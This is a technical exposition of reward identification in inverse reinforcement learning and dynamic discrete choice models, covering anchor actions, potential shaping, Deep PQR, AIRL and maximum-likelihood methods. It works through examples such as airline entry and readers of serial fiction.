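This correction is wrong when actions affect the future, as the two-state example shows. Suppose a rival method learns the agent's behaviour perfectly and returns log π as its reward, which is a valid reward for that behaviour. Subtracting the reward for waiting from the reward for acting then gives only the log-odds of acting, which are log 0.5 − log 0.5 = 0 in A and log 0.2 − log 0.8 = −1.39 in B. If waiting has zero reward, the true rewards for acting are 4.23 in A and −5.62 in B.

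The subtracted reward no longer explains the behaviour. An agent with this reward and a discount factor of 0.9 would act 36% of the time in A and 31% in B, whereas the recorded agent acts 50% of the time in A and 20% in B. Subtraction is not potential shaping, because it adjusts for the present state without a matching adjustment for the next one.

The right correction is to find the potential that brings the anchor's reward to its known level. For an estimated reward r̂, it solves

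Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′) | s, anchor] = g(s) − r̂(s,anchor).

The analyst then uses this Φ to shape the reward of every action. In the two-state example, using log π gives a Φ of 6.93 in A and 2.23 in B. The corrected rewards for acting exactly match the true rewards, at −0.69 + 6.93 − 0.9 × 2.23 = 4.23 in A and −1.61 + 2.23 − 0.9 × 6.93 = −5.62 in B.

Any rival that had learned the behaviour well could have reached the anchored reward in this way. The grounding most clearly disadvantaged MaxEnt-IRL, because the difference between two Q-values gives the log-odds. For D-AIRL, the procedure makes little sense if the fitted reward depended only on the state, because the reward would then be the same for all five actions and subtracting the reward of action 0 would leave zero everywhere. The experiment shows that using the anchor equation works better than ignoring it. It is weak evidence that Deep PQR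 learns more from the data than its rivals do, particularly since Deep PQR can take its policy from AIRL.

### A test without a true anchor

Geng and colleagues also tested a case that suits D-AIRL, in which the reward depends only on the state. No action then has a payoff of zero in every state, so they picked an anchor action arbitrarily. As the theory predicts, D-AIRL recovered the reward better than Deep PQR did. However, the supplement's formula for this reward still contains the action, so it is unclear exactly what they simulated.

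Suppose that in the two-state example, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each period in A and 0 for each period in B, whatever it does. If an analyst assumes that waiting always has zero reward, the anchored method has to explain the agent's preference for A through the rewards for moving. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in A forever is worth 10, so the method assigns a reward of −9 to leaving A and +9 to leaving B for A. These rewards reproduce the agent's choices perfectly, but they replace the reward for each period in A with a one-time reward for moving there and a penalty for leaving.

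### The units of the reward

Up to now, the taste shocks have had unit scale. Deep PQR allows another scale through a *temperature* α, which sets how random the agent's choices are. The logit rule becomes

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α).

A high temperature α makes the agent nearly indifferent to differences in Q, and a temperature near zero makes it pick the best action almost every time. Observed choices determine only Q divided by α, so an agent with large rewards and a high temperature can't be distinguished from one with proportionally smaller rewards and a lower temperature.

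If the anchor action's reward is zero, the recovered reward is proportional to the temperature α that the analyst assumes. Geng and colleagues prove this in a third theorem. The two-state example gives rewards of 4.23 and −5.62 at α = 1, and 8.46 and −11.23 at α = 2. A wrong temperature changes the size of the rewards but not their signs, order or ratios.

A nonzero anchor payoff stays fixed while the rest of the reward scales with the temperature. If waiting paid 1 in both states, the recovered reward for acting in A would be 5.23 at a temperature of one and 9.46 at two. Knowing the anchor payoff in dollars is therefore not enough to put the other rewards in dollars. The analyst also needs a fact that the choice data don't provide, such as the payoff of a second action in some state. For Zurcher's buses, Rust had the recorded cost of a replacement engine.

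In the main synthetic comparison, Geng and colleagues gave Deep PQR the true temperature and discount factor, and they tested its sensitivity to each in separate experiments. If the analyst assumes twice the true temperature, every reward doubles, and the mean squared error is as large as if the method had returned zero for every action. Halving the rewards corrects the error once the true temperature is known. Multiplying all the rewards by one number cannot correct a wrong discount factor. In the two-state example, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 multiplies the reward for acting by 2.1 in A and by 1.8 in B.

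### When the agent rarely takes the anchor action

The anchor equation treats −log π(anchor|s) as a reward. As Kang points out in the lecture notes on offline methods, this quantity is bounded only if the anchor's probability stays above a positive minimum in every state. The logit model guarantees such a minimum when Q-values are bounded and there are finitely many actions, but the minimum may be tiny, in which case the data will contain few examples for estimating the anchor's probability where it is that low.

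Suppose an analyst's estimate of the anchor probability is half the true value in every state. This adds log 2, or 0.69, to −log π(anchor) in each period, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it adds 0.69/(1 − 0.9) = 6.9 to V. Rewards change much less, because the error also raises the value of the next state. Apart from any change in log π(a|s), each reward rises by 6.9 − 0.9 × 6.9 = 0.69.

An error in only some states is far more harmful. This table shows what happens in the two-state example when the analyst underestimates how often the agent waits.

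| Estimated probability of waiting | V(A) | V(B) | r(A,act) | r(B,act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 50% in A, 80% in B | 6.93 | 2.23 | 4.23 | −5.62 |
| Halved in both states | 13.86 | 9.16 | 5.33 | −3.82 |
| Halved in A only | 13.86 | 2.23 | 11.57 | −11.85 |

The mistake about A alone more than doubles both rewards, including the one for B, where the estimated probabilities are correct. A rare anchor tends to produce uneven errors like this because how often it appears in each region of the data varies by chance. If the agent takes the anchor 1% of the time, 1,000 visits to similar states will include it about ten times. The count could easily be seven or thirteen, which changes the log of the estimated probability by about 0.3. If the anchor leaves the agent in the same kind of state, the anchor equation turns that into an error of about 3 in V.

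Analysts often impose a floor on the estimated probabilities, such as 1%, to keep the logs from becoming extreme, but the floor introduces its own bias. If the true probability is 0.1%, a 1% floor makes the estimate of −log π(anchor) too low by 2.3, however much data the analyst collects.

Deep PQR also learns Q_A only from the transitions that follow the anchor action, so it has little training data when that action is rare. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* measures this effect in a version of the original synthetic environment with five state variables. Deep PQR's mean squared error was 2.60 with 311 anchor transitions, 1.48 with 1,559, and 0.70 with 6,280. The total number of records also rose across these settings, from about 2,000 to 25,000, so the extra anchor transitions don't account for all of the improvement.

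Another test kept the total number of transitions fixed and raised the number of actions from 5 to 40, which cut the number of anchor transitions from about 6,400 to 800. Deep PQR's error rose above 4. The error of a successor method that learns from the transitions after every action stayed below 0.5, which suggests that most of Deep PQR's error came from discarding the other transitions. The paper describes this test as a quick pilot, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact numbers. The networks in these simulations were also fitted for only eight rounds. At a discount factor of 0.9, eight rounds from a starting guess of zero leave 43% of the initial gap to the solution, so some of the error may come from stopping early.

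Even an action the agent chooses often can be a poor anchor if repeating it would lead to states the agent never reaches. Zurcher kept the existing engine in almost every month, so using "keep" as the anchor would provide plenty of transitions to learn from. But the anchor equation sums over a future in which he keeps the same engine forever, so the network would have to extrapolate to mileages that no bus in the records reached.

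In 2023, Geng and colleagues returned to the problem of too many states. They used estimated Q-functions to group similar states before fitting a conventional econometric model.

### Airlines deciding where to fly

*Deep PQR* applies its method to real data on US airlines, an industry economists have studied for decades. Geng and colleagues took the 60 metropolitan areas with the most itineraries in 2002 and studied which routes between them each of 11 carriers chose to serve. The state describes the two cities, the carrier and its competitors on the route. Not serving a route is the anchor action, and its reward is fixed at zero. The discount factor is 0.95.

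The usual doubt about setting the payoff of exit to zero applies to a carrier that already flies a route, because staying out then means withdrawing. The general model in *Simulating the Dynamic Effects of Horizontal Mergers* (Benkard, Bodoh-Creed and Lazarev, 2010) includes a sell-off value that a firm can receive when it exits, which a payoff of zero would rule out.

The number of markets that Geng and colleagues report is puzzling. They define a market as a one-way route, such as Denver to Chicago, but count 1,770 markets among 60 areas. That is the number of city pairs without regard to direction, and there are 3,540 one-way routes.

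The dates are a bigger problem. The supplement gives 2013 and 2014 as the training period and January 2015 as the test period, yet its list of carriers includes TWA, America West, Northwest and Continental. Slides by Lazarev (2016), which share the 2010 paper's title, date American's merger with TWA to 2001, US Airways' with America West to 2005, Delta's with Northwest to 2008 and United's with Continental to 2010. Four of the 11 carriers had merged into others on the list before the stated period began, TWA more than a decade earlier. Manzanares, who co-wrote *Deep PQR*, knew this history well, and wrote in *Essays on the Analysis of High-Dimensional Dynamic Games and Data Combination* (2016) that five mergers since 2005 had reduced the number of major US carriers from eight to four. Either the dates or the carrier list must be wrong, or the data kept old carrier labels long after the mergers.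 Until someone establishes which, any conclusion about a particular year is doubtful.

Geng and colleagues report that Deep PQR predicted the carriers' decisions better than SPL-GD, as measured by the likelihood of the observed choices. This comparison is a fair test of whether a flexible network predicts entry better than a linear formula, but it does not test the recovered rewards, since any other anchor payoff would give the same likelihood.

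Deep PQR also examines whether the rewards are plausible. The five most rewarding markets for American Airlines all start in Dallas, its biggest hub, where connecting flights lower the cost of serving a route. (The chart labels one of the five "Dallas to Australia", apparently a misreading of AUS, which stands for Austin in the paper's list of cities.) The pattern makes sense, but it would probably appear even in a crude table of how often American enters each market. The estimates are also likely to be least reliable at hubs. If American serves nearly every large market from Dallas, it almost never takes the anchor action there, so the log of the anchor's probability is hard to estimate. The rewards also have no monetary unit, because the data don't fix the temperature.

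For the counterfactual, Geng and colleagues raised the number of non-stop competitors in every market from five to nine and computed each carrier's average entry reward and entry probability. Most carriers became less likely to enter as competition grew, and the smaller ones reacted most. This matches earlier economic research, but predicting entry did not require a reward function, because the number of competitors is part of the state and the first-stage policy already gives an entry probability for every state. The reward would have been necessary if the transition law had also changed, for example because rivals had begun to respond differently to a new entrant. Markets with nine competitors must also be rare in the data, since the list has only ten other carriers.

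American was the exception, as its probability of entry seemed to rise with the number of competitors. Geng and colleagues suspect an unobserved cause that affects both. For instance, a convention centre or a growing local industry could draw American and its rivals to the same city, and a model without data on that demand would attribute American's entry to the presence of its rivals. They propose combining Deep PQR with instrumental variables, a technique that uses changes in competition unrelated to such hidden demand. Benkard and colleagues had dealt with part of the problem in their model of airline entry by including profitability shocks for each city, which affect every route out of it at once. Deep PQR has no such term. It assumes that whatever the analyst doesn't observe is independent from one choice to the next, and fixing the payoff of staying out doesn't make that assumption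 true.

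## Adversarial learning with and without a known exit payoff

Deep PQR can take its policy from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) and discard the reward that AIRL learns. For that reward, AIRL assumes that the agent's immediate payoff depends only on the state, instead of using an anchor action, and it tries to learn the shaping term. A later version for customer data, by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), again uses an anchor, the payoff of leaving permanently.

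### A classifier and an imitator

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set two learners against each other. An imitator acts in the environment under its own policy π. A classifier, the discriminator, takes a single transition from state s through action a to next state s′ and estimates the probability D that it came from the recorded expert and not from the imitator. Its formula is

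D = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s))

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + β h(s′) − h(s).

Both g and h are neural networks. Fu and colleagues intend g to become the reward and h to absorb any potential shaping.

Training alternates between updating the classifier on a mixture of expert and imitator transitions and improving the imitator's policy with log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. This reward simplifies to f(s,a,s′) − log π(a|s), so the imitator maximizes its total score plus an entropy bonus, as in the soft Bellman model. The original AIRL has to run the imitator's policy during training, so it needs the environment or a simulator of it, and a fixed log of past decisions is not enough.

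Suppose the imitator ends up matching the expert exactly. The best classifier then gives every transition a probability of one half, which requires exp f = π, or

f(s,a,s′) = log π(a|s).

Kang points out that economists already get this from the Hotz-Miller inversion. Without the split into g and h, the learned reward would be log π, which fits any behaviour, so whatever AIRL adds has to come from the split.

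In a simple case it adds a lot. Take the agent from the previous section that earns 1 for each period in state A and 0 for each period in B, with a discount factor of 0.9. It ends up in A with probability 0.71 from either state. At the optimum, the scores for staying in A and for leaving it are

g(A) + 0.9 h(A) − h(A) = log 0.71

g(A) + 0.9 h(B) − h(A) = log 0.29.

Subtracting one from the other gives h(A) − h(B) = 1. Substituting this into the equations for A and B gives g(A) − g(B) = 1, the true difference in reward. The anchored method, with waiting wrongly fixed at zero, gave −9 for leaving A and +9 for returning to it.

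### Where the separation fails

Kang lists the conditions under which this works in general. The true reward and g must depend only on the state, transitions must be deterministic, the states must be connected in a particular way, and training must reach the exact optimum. Under these conditions, h = V + c and g = r + (1 − β)c for some constant c.

If g may also depend on the action, the ambiguity returns at once. For any function h,

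g(s,a) = log π(a|s) + h(s) − β h(s′)

produces the optimal score. Fu and colleagues showed the effect in random environments with 16 states and four actions, where every action in one particular state paid 1 and everything else paid nothing. AIRL recovered this reward when g depended only on the state. When g could depend on the action, AIRL returned a shaped reward, and after a change in the transition law, an agent optimizing that reward did only slightly better than one acting at random.

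Random transitions cause two problems. The score depends on the next state s′ through h(s′), but log π(a|s) does not, so the two generally cannot be equal. Even if they are equal on average, the reward may still be ambiguous. For example, suppose a customer chooses each morning between tea and a surprise cup, which is equally likely to be coffee or cocoa. The state is the drink in hand, and the reward depends only on the state. Raising the reward for coffee by 1 and lowering the reward for cocoa by 1 leaves the average reward of the surprise cup unchanged, so the customer's choices stay the same and cannot reveal whether the customer prefers coffee to cocoa.

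This example contradicts a theorem in Fu and colleagues' paper that allows random transitions as long as the states are connected. The three drinks are connected in the paper's sense. The proof goes from "the average potential of the next state is the same for every action" to "every possible next state has the same potential", which follows only if each action leads to a single state. Kang replaces this step with the extra condition that only a constant potential has the same average under every action. AIRL still found the reward in the 16-state experiment, where transitions were probably random too because the transition matrices were randomly drawn. A coincidence like the one with coffee and cocoa is unlikely when four actions each lead to a different mixture of 16 states. Deterministic transitions are therefore part of a set of sufficient conditions, but AIRL can sometimes succeed without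 them.

The connection condition links two states if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and it requires a chain of such links between any two states. An environment that alternates between day and night states fails this condition because no state can lead to both a day state and a night state. Adding one constant to h for day states and another for night states then changes the day rewards relative to the night rewards, but not the policy. The agent cannot choose between day and night, so one cannot infer from its choices which it prefers. Kang also requires every state to be the next state in some transition. If every reader starts a story at chapter one and never returns to it, for example, the reward at chapter one stays undetermined.

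Training on hard problems may stop well short of the exact optimum. Fu and colleagues trained AIRL on a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned the ant to face forwards and made it crawl on its hind legs. It scored 130.3, far below the 315.5 from training on the true reward. But a policy copied from GAIL, an adversarial method that imitates behaviour without recovering a reward, failed to move the ant forwards and scored −58.8.

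### A known payoff for leaving

State-only rewards make little sense for someone deciding whether to pay for the next episode of a serial. They would imply that paying for it and walking away give the same immediate payoff. In *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, Lee, Sudhir and Wang let g depend on the action and add two constraints, which Rawat and Rust set out:

g(s,exit) = 0 in every state s

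h(end) = 0,

where "end" is an absorbing state, one that the reader enters by leaving the serial and never comes out of. At a perfect optimum, the score for leaving gives

log π(exit|s) = g(s,exit) + β h(end) − h(s) = −h(s).

So h(s) equals −log π(exit|s). This is the true soft value V(s) if leaving really is worth zero, because V(s) is always the Q-value of an action minus the log of its probability. With deterministic transitions, the reward for reading follows by substitution:

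g(s,read) = log π(read|s) + h(s) − β h(s′).

The first constraint supplies one number for each state where the reader is still active, and the second supplies the number for the end state. Without the second, h(end) could be 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, that would raise h by 0.9 in every active state. It would also raise the reward for reading by 0.09, except where the next state is the end.

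Suppose a long serial alternates between strong and weak episodes, and readers quit 5% of the time when the next episode is strong and 20% of the time when it is weak. The soft values are −log 0.05 = 3.00 and −log 0.20 = 1.61. The rewards for reading are then 1.50 for a strong episode and −1.31 for a weak one, so readers put up with the weak episodes to reach the strong ones.

Errors in the anchor's estimated probability distort V less when the anchor is an absorbing exit than when it is waiting. At a discount factor of 0.9, halving the estimated probability of waiting in every state raised V by 6.9, because the error recurs in every period. With an absorbing exit, the same error counts only once and raises V by 0.69. Exits may still be scarce, because each reader can leave a given serial only once. Readers also rarely announce that they have left, so researchers must choose how long an absence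 has to last before it counts as an exit.

The true payoff for leaving may not be zero. If it is some other constant, such as the value of whatever else the reader would do with the time, every estimated reward for reading shifts by the same amount. A payoff that varies between episodes is a bigger problem because it shifts the rewards by different amounts. Suppose quitting on a cliffhanger feels bad and has a payoff of −1, while quitting anywhere else has a payoff of 0. The anchored method will add 1 to the reward for reading the episode after the cliffhanger and subtract 0.9 from the reward for reading the episode that ends on it. Cliffhangers do affect such readers. *Selected Abstracts*, Lee's summaries of recent research, describes a study with Kumar and Sudhir of 10,000 series and over a million users, in which strong cliffhangers kept people paying even after the platform sharply cut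 the wait for free episodes. Choices alone cannot show whether a cliffhanger makes the next episode more enjoyable or makes leaving more unpleasant.

### Readers who pay and readers who wait

Lee and colleagues applied their model to 15 months of reading and payment records from a fiction platform and included the chapter text in the state. Readers may have different preferences, which a single reward would not distinguish. econirl's *Content consumption with latent viewer types* illustrates this with simulated viewers, some of whom binge on one category while others soon tire of it and leave. A method that estimates one reward for all viewers fits one type and misses the other.

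The remedy is *expectation-maximization*, a standard procedure for sorting people into unlabelled groups. The analyst chooses the number of groups and makes an initial guess at each group's policy. The expectation step then computes the probability that each reader belongs to each group, which is proportional to the group's share of the population times the probability that its policy gives to all of that reader's choices. Suppose two equally large groups pay for 60% and 10% of locked episodes. A reader who pays twice and then waits once has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 under the first policy and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 under the second. The reader therefore has a 94% probability of belonging to the first group. The maximization step retrains each group's reward, shaping term and policy, weighting every reader's transitions by these probabilities. The two steps repeat until the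 estimates stop changing. Economists were already using this procedure with two-step estimators. In *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models* (2019), Adusumilli and Eckardt credit Arcidiacono and Miller with first advocating that use.

Two groups, which Lee and colleagues call "Pay & Read" and "Wait & Read", account for most of the reading on the platform and nearly all of the purchases. In the counterfactuals, free access to weaker episodes keeps readers engaged in the story if they have a high willingness to pay, and they can buy more later as a result. Charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free raises revenue while preserving overall use.

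Rawat and Rust report that the model, estimated on a control group, accurately predicted how a treatment group's behaviour changed in a field experiment. That is much better evidence than a close fit to the original choices, but it isn't direct evidence about the reward, because several rewards may imply the same response to a given treatment.

The true rewards of real readers are unknown, so testing reward recovery requires simulated readers. econirl's *AIRL-Het*, a re-implementation of the anchored method, was tested on a simulated serial with 61 states and two groups of readers, who could read, wait or leave. It assigned 89.5% of trajectories to the correct group. In the group with the worse fit, the total variation distance between the recovered and true policies was 0.059, which means that roughly 6% of the probability was on the wrong actions.

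The same test measured regret, the value lost by acting on the recovered reward after something has changed.

| Change | Largest regret in either group |
|---|---|
| Removing an action | 0.007 |
| Shifting the reward | 0.015 |
| Changing the transition law | 0.119 |

The last figure is eight times the second. A misplaced shaping term would do harm when transitions change, but one simulated environment can't show how much of the gap this explains. econirl's version also gives no standard errors, so an analyst who uses it on real data can't tell from its output how precise the reward estimates are.

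### Does the anchor work when transitions are random?

Kang argues that an exit anchor fixes AIRL "only under deterministic transitions". econirl's account of the anchored method has no such restriction. According to that account, the method requires a known or separately estimated transition law, and the two constraints resolve the ambiguity. Both positions have some merit, as a change to the serial shows.

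Suppose the next episode is equally likely to be strong or weak, whatever came before, and readers still quit at rates of 5% and 20%. Leaving still always leads to the end state, so V is 3.00 and 1.61 as before. The rewards for reading are now 0.87 and −0.69. No other rewards explain the choices when the reward for leaving is fixed at zero, so the anchor identifies the rewards despite the random transitions.

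However, AIRL's classifier would not settle on them. Each time someone reads, the score includes 0.9 h(s′), which is higher if the next episode is strong and lower if it is weak. The target, log π(read|s), doesn't depend on which episode comes next. The classifier can reduce this mismatch by making h flatter than V. That worsens the fit for readers who leave, but few do, and the classifier minimizes its total loss. Suppose the imitator already matches the readers perfectly and the classifier trains on unlimited data.

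| | Strong episode next | Weak episode next |
|---|---|---|
| True reward for reading | 0.87 | −0.69 |
| Classifier's best fit | 0.21 | −0.10 |
| True rate of quitting | 5% | 20% |
| Rate of quitting implied by that fit | 12% | 15% |

An imitator trained on the fitted rewards would stop matching the readers, and adversarial training would start again, so training does not settle at the true reward. Kang's objection is therefore right about AIRL's score as Fu and colleagues wrote it, and the problem gets worse as exits become rarer.

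The fault lies in the sampled next state, though, and the analyst can replace h(s′) with its average over the transition law. Kang discusses a 2024 method by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that does this with a learned model of the transitions, and objects that the repair still leaves the reward without a normalization. The two exit constraints supply one. With both changes in place, the score for leaving still gives h(s) = −log π(exit|s), and the score for reading gives

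g(s,read) = log π(read|s) + h(s) − β E[h(s′) | s,read],

which is the ordinary anchor-action recovery. "Only under deterministic transitions" is too strong for this combination, although any error in the learned transition model will carry over into the reward.

How much this matters for the fiction platform depends on what counts as random. Chapter 13 always follows chapter 12, so the next text is fixed, which favours Lee and colleagues. But a reader who has not read chapter 13 can only guess how good it is. Rawat and Rust note that it is unclear how to specify or estimate such beliefs, and that methods that work directly from observed transitions implicitly assume rational expectations. If the state consists of the chapter alone, the model makes the stronger assumption that readers know the next chapter's value before opening it.

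The adversarial training is not what identifies the reward either. Kang notes that under deterministic transitions, fitting the choice probabilities by maximum likelihood and applying the same anchor would recover the same reward. The case for a classifier therefore has to be statistical. Rawat and Rust cite Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2023), who found that in adversarial estimation of economic models, a classifier in effect picks out the most informative features of the data, and the resulting estimates are fully efficient if the model is correct. This is a reason to expect good performance in large problems, but it does not remove the bias in the table, which comes from a score that cannot fit the data.

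### Robots and customers

The assumption that the reward depends only on the state suits a robot that has to reach a place. In another of Fu and colleagues' tests, a point had to reach a target in a small maze, and the gap in the maze's wall moved from the left side to the right after training. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the target consistently. The other methods had learned to repeat the old route, which was now blocked. An exit anchor would not have helped, because neither the point nor the ant has the option to quit with a known payoff.

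The restriction makes AIRL perform worse when rewards depend directly on actions. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task where AIRL only had to imitate the expert, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the version with action-dependent rewards scored 1,839.8, slightly above the expert's 1,811.2. On a swimming task, the two versions scored nearly the same, at 136.4 and 139.1. For customers and firms, rewards nearly always depend directly on actions, because actions come with prices, fees and costs. But leaving often ends the relationship, and its payoff may be close to constant.

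Choices can refute the state-only assumption. This is an advantage over setting the payoff for leaving to zero, which fits every possible set of choice probabilities. In the two-state example from the bus-engine section, the agent waits half the time in A and 80% of the time in B, so it ends up in A with probability 0.5 from A and 0.2 from B. Any state-only reward would make those two probabilities equal, whatever the discount factor, so no such reward can explain this agent's choices.

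## Offline maximum-likelihood learning as structural estimation

AIRL needs an environment in which its imitator can act and a classifier to evaluate the imitator's behaviour. Another line of work drops the classifier and maximizes the likelihood, as Rust did for the bus engines, usually with a neural network in place of the cost formula. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to machine-learning researchers. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) presented it as structural estimation, which means estimating the preferences inside a model of decision-making to predict behaviour under new conditions. Both versions need the environment or a simulator of it. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and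 colleagues, 2023) removed that need, so the method can learn offline from a fixed log of past decisions.

### A likelihood with a decision problem inside it

The analyst writes the reward as r(s,a;θ), where θ is a list of parameters. In Rust's model θ held a replacement cost and the slope of a cost curve. Here it usually holds the weights of a network. The method searches for the θ that maximizes

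L(θ) = E_expert[Σₜ βᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)],

where π_θ is the soft-optimal policy for that reward. The outer problem chooses θ, and the inner problem works out how an agent with that reward would behave. Rust's nested algorithm has the same structure. The difference is the weight βᵗ, which makes a late choice count for less than an early one, whereas Rust counted every month equally.

These weights simplify the likelihood a great deal. By the logit rule and the soft Bellman equation, each term is

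log π_θ(a|s) = r(s,a;θ) + β E[V_θ(s′) | s,a] − V_θ(s).

In the discounted sum, the value of the next state in one period cancels the value of the present state in the following period. Only the first state's value survives:

L(θ) = E_expert[Σₜ βᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ;θ)] − E[V_θ(s₀)].

The first part is the total reward the expert collects. The second is the most any policy could achieve from the same starting point, counting the entropy bonus.

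To improve θ, the analyst needs the gradient of L. A small change in the reward affects V_θ(s₀) directly, through the rewards along the agent's path, and indirectly, because the agent adjusts its policy. The indirect effect is zero to first order, since the policy was already optimal. That leaves

∇L(θ) = E_expert[Σₜ βᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ;θ)] − E_model[Σₜ βᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ;θ)],

where the second average follows the policy π_θ. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance and traffic, ∇r is simply the list of features. The gradient is then the expert's discounted feature totals minus the model's. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, had already shown that for such rewards, Rust's algorithm and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning climb the same gradient.

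The two-state example from the bus-engine section illustrates this. The agent waits half the time in A and 80% of the time in B, acting moves it to the other state, and β is 0.9. Each of the four rewards is a separate parameter, and every record starts in A. When all four rewards are set to zero, the model's probability of waiting is one half in both states.

| State and action | Expert's discounted count | Model's discounted count | Gradient |
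|---|---|---|---|
| A, wait | 1.92 | 2.75 | −0.83 |
| A, act | 1.92 | 2.75 | −0.83 |
| B, wait | 4.93 | 2.25 | 2.68 |
| B, act | 1.23 | 2.25 | −1.02 |

The first step raises the reward for waiting in B, which the expert does far more often than the model, and lowers the other three rewards.

### One policy step for each reward step

Rust's algorithm solves the inner problem completely before it moves θ at all. Zeng and colleagues' algorithm has a single loop, which alternates between the two problems:

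1. Estimate the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Replace the policy with one whose probabilities are proportional to exp Q.
3. Draw one trajectory from the expert's record and one from the new policy.
4. Add up the discounted reward gradients along each trajectory, subtract the second total from the first, and move θ a small step in that direction.

The policy can lag behind the reward, so that step 4 compares the expert with an agent optimized for an earlier reward. *Structural Estimation* bounds this lag in its convergence proof. With exact Q-functions, each round shrinks the old error in Q by a factor of β and adds an error proportional to the latest change in the reward. If no step changes any reward by more than δ, the lag settles at no more than 2δ/(1 − β)², or 200δ when β is 0.9. This worst-case bound explains why the reward has to change slowly.

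If the step size shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds, the average squared gradient shrinks at the same rate, down to a floor set by the error in estimating Q. The algorithm is therefore guaranteed to get close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but for a neural network this could be a poor local maximum. The constant in the bound also grows with the square root of the number of states times the number of actions, so the bound is weaker for the very large state spaces the method is meant to handle. Zeng and colleagues concede this dependence and point to their experiments.

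The algorithm also does not guarantee that every step will improve the likelihood. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) provide this guarantee in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*. They predict the gain from a new reward while holding the old policy fixed. This overstates the gain, because the model would adapt to the new reward and do better under it. They bound the overstatement by the size of the change in reward and accept only changes that still improve the likelihood after allowing for it. The guarantee assumes exact policy computation, and their practical algorithm approximates this procedure with adaptive step sizes. They report that it matches or beats the best existing methods on simulated robots and on a dataset of animal behaviour.

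Zeng and colleagues also prove that when the reward is linear in its parameters, the likelihood is concave, so every stationary point is a global maximum. Rust's equally weighted likelihood lacks this property, and they cite one of his groups of buses as a counterexample. The proof connects the likelihood to the maximum-entropy problem of finding the most random policy whose discounted feature totals match the expert's. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers on that problem's matching constraints.

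A further result covers sampling error. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.9, the stated condition for getting within 0.1 of the best likelihood with 95% confidence is about 74,000 expert trajectories, while the robot experiments used five. The proof applies a bound for a reward chosen in advance to one fitted to the same data, so a full proof would probably require even more trajectories.

### Where the likelihood is flat

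L depends on θ only through the policy, and potential shaping leaves the policy unchanged, so the likelihood is constant along every shaping direction as long as the transition law stays fixed. In the formula for L, shaping adds the potential of the first state to both parts, and the two additions cancel.

The gradient table also shows the flatness. Raising the potential of A by 1 changes the four rewards, in the table's order, by 0.1, 1, 0 and −0.9. Multiplying each change by its gradient entry and adding the results gives zero, apart from rounding. The same holds at every θ, so exact gradient steps never move the reward along a shaping direction, and any potential in the initial reward is still there at the end of training.

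Starting from zero, plain gradient ascent in this example converges to the reward with the smallest sum of squares among all those that explain the choices:

| State and action | Waiting fixed at zero | Gradient ascent from zero |
|---|---|---|
| A, wait | 0 | 0.09 |
| A, act | 4.23 | −0.33 |
| B, wait | 0 | 0.60 |
| B, act | −5.62 | −0.36 |

Both columns reproduce the agent's choices exactly, so they have the same likelihood, but they differ on whether the agent likes acting in A. The rewards in the second column depend only on the agent's choices and the starting point, and a different starting point would have produced different rewards.

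With a neural network, the selection is harder to describe because it depends on the architecture, the random initial weights, and the optimizer. In the offline experiments, Zeng and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units using Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so even the smallest-squares rule no longer applies. A penalty on large rewards would make the selection explicit, but the selection would still not be evidence about the expert. Kang makes the same point about IQ-Learn, a method that learns a Q-function, computes the reward from it, and uses a penalty that favors one member of the family.

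Restricting the form of the reward can remove flat directions, because shaping creates one only if the restricted form can express the shaped reward. Rust's linear cost function removes nearly all of these directions. A reward that depends only on the state does too, if the transitions are varied enough. In both cases, the accuracy of the estimated reward depends on how accurate the restriction is.

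#### Is there an anchor?

*Structural Estimation* does contain the econometricians' anchor, in two corollaries about linear rewards. If the analyst knows the true reward of a reference action in every state, the maximum-likelihood solution is unique, and the algorithm's estimates converge to it. Without that knowledge, Zeng and colleagues write, there is no guarantee that the parameters converge, although the policy still approaches the expert's. This is Magnac and Thesmar's condition. (Strictly, it makes the reward unique. The parameters are unique only if no two settings of θ give the same reward, so the features must not duplicate one another.)

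This condition is part of the method's theory, but the algorithm never uses it. Each step is an unconstrained gradient update of θ, so the reference action's reward can move away from its known value. The 2022 version mentions only in passing that rewards have limited identifiability, and the offline formulation has no reference action.

The analyst could easily add the anchor constraint by building the network so that its output for the anchor action is always g(s), and training it only on the other actions. No flat direction would then remain, because only one value function is consistent with both the choices and a given anchor payoff.

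### Learning from a fixed log

The offline version uses a small dataset of expert trajectories and a large log of transitions, which may come from much worse behaviour. Zeng and colleagues use the log to train several networks, each of which predicts a normal distribution for the next state. Together, these networks form the world model, an estimate of the transition law. The method then solves the inner decision problem within the world model and uses the expert's real trajectories only in the first half of the gradient.

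A policy trained inside a learned model tends to exploit the model's mistakes. If the log contains no falls, for example, the model may predict that a robot leaning at 60 degrees will glide forward. The remedy is pessimism, which penalizes the agent in the inner problem for any state and action where the model's prediction is uncertain. One version bases the penalty on the largest spread that any of the model's networks predicts for the next state. The penalty keeps the agent in situations that the log covers well.

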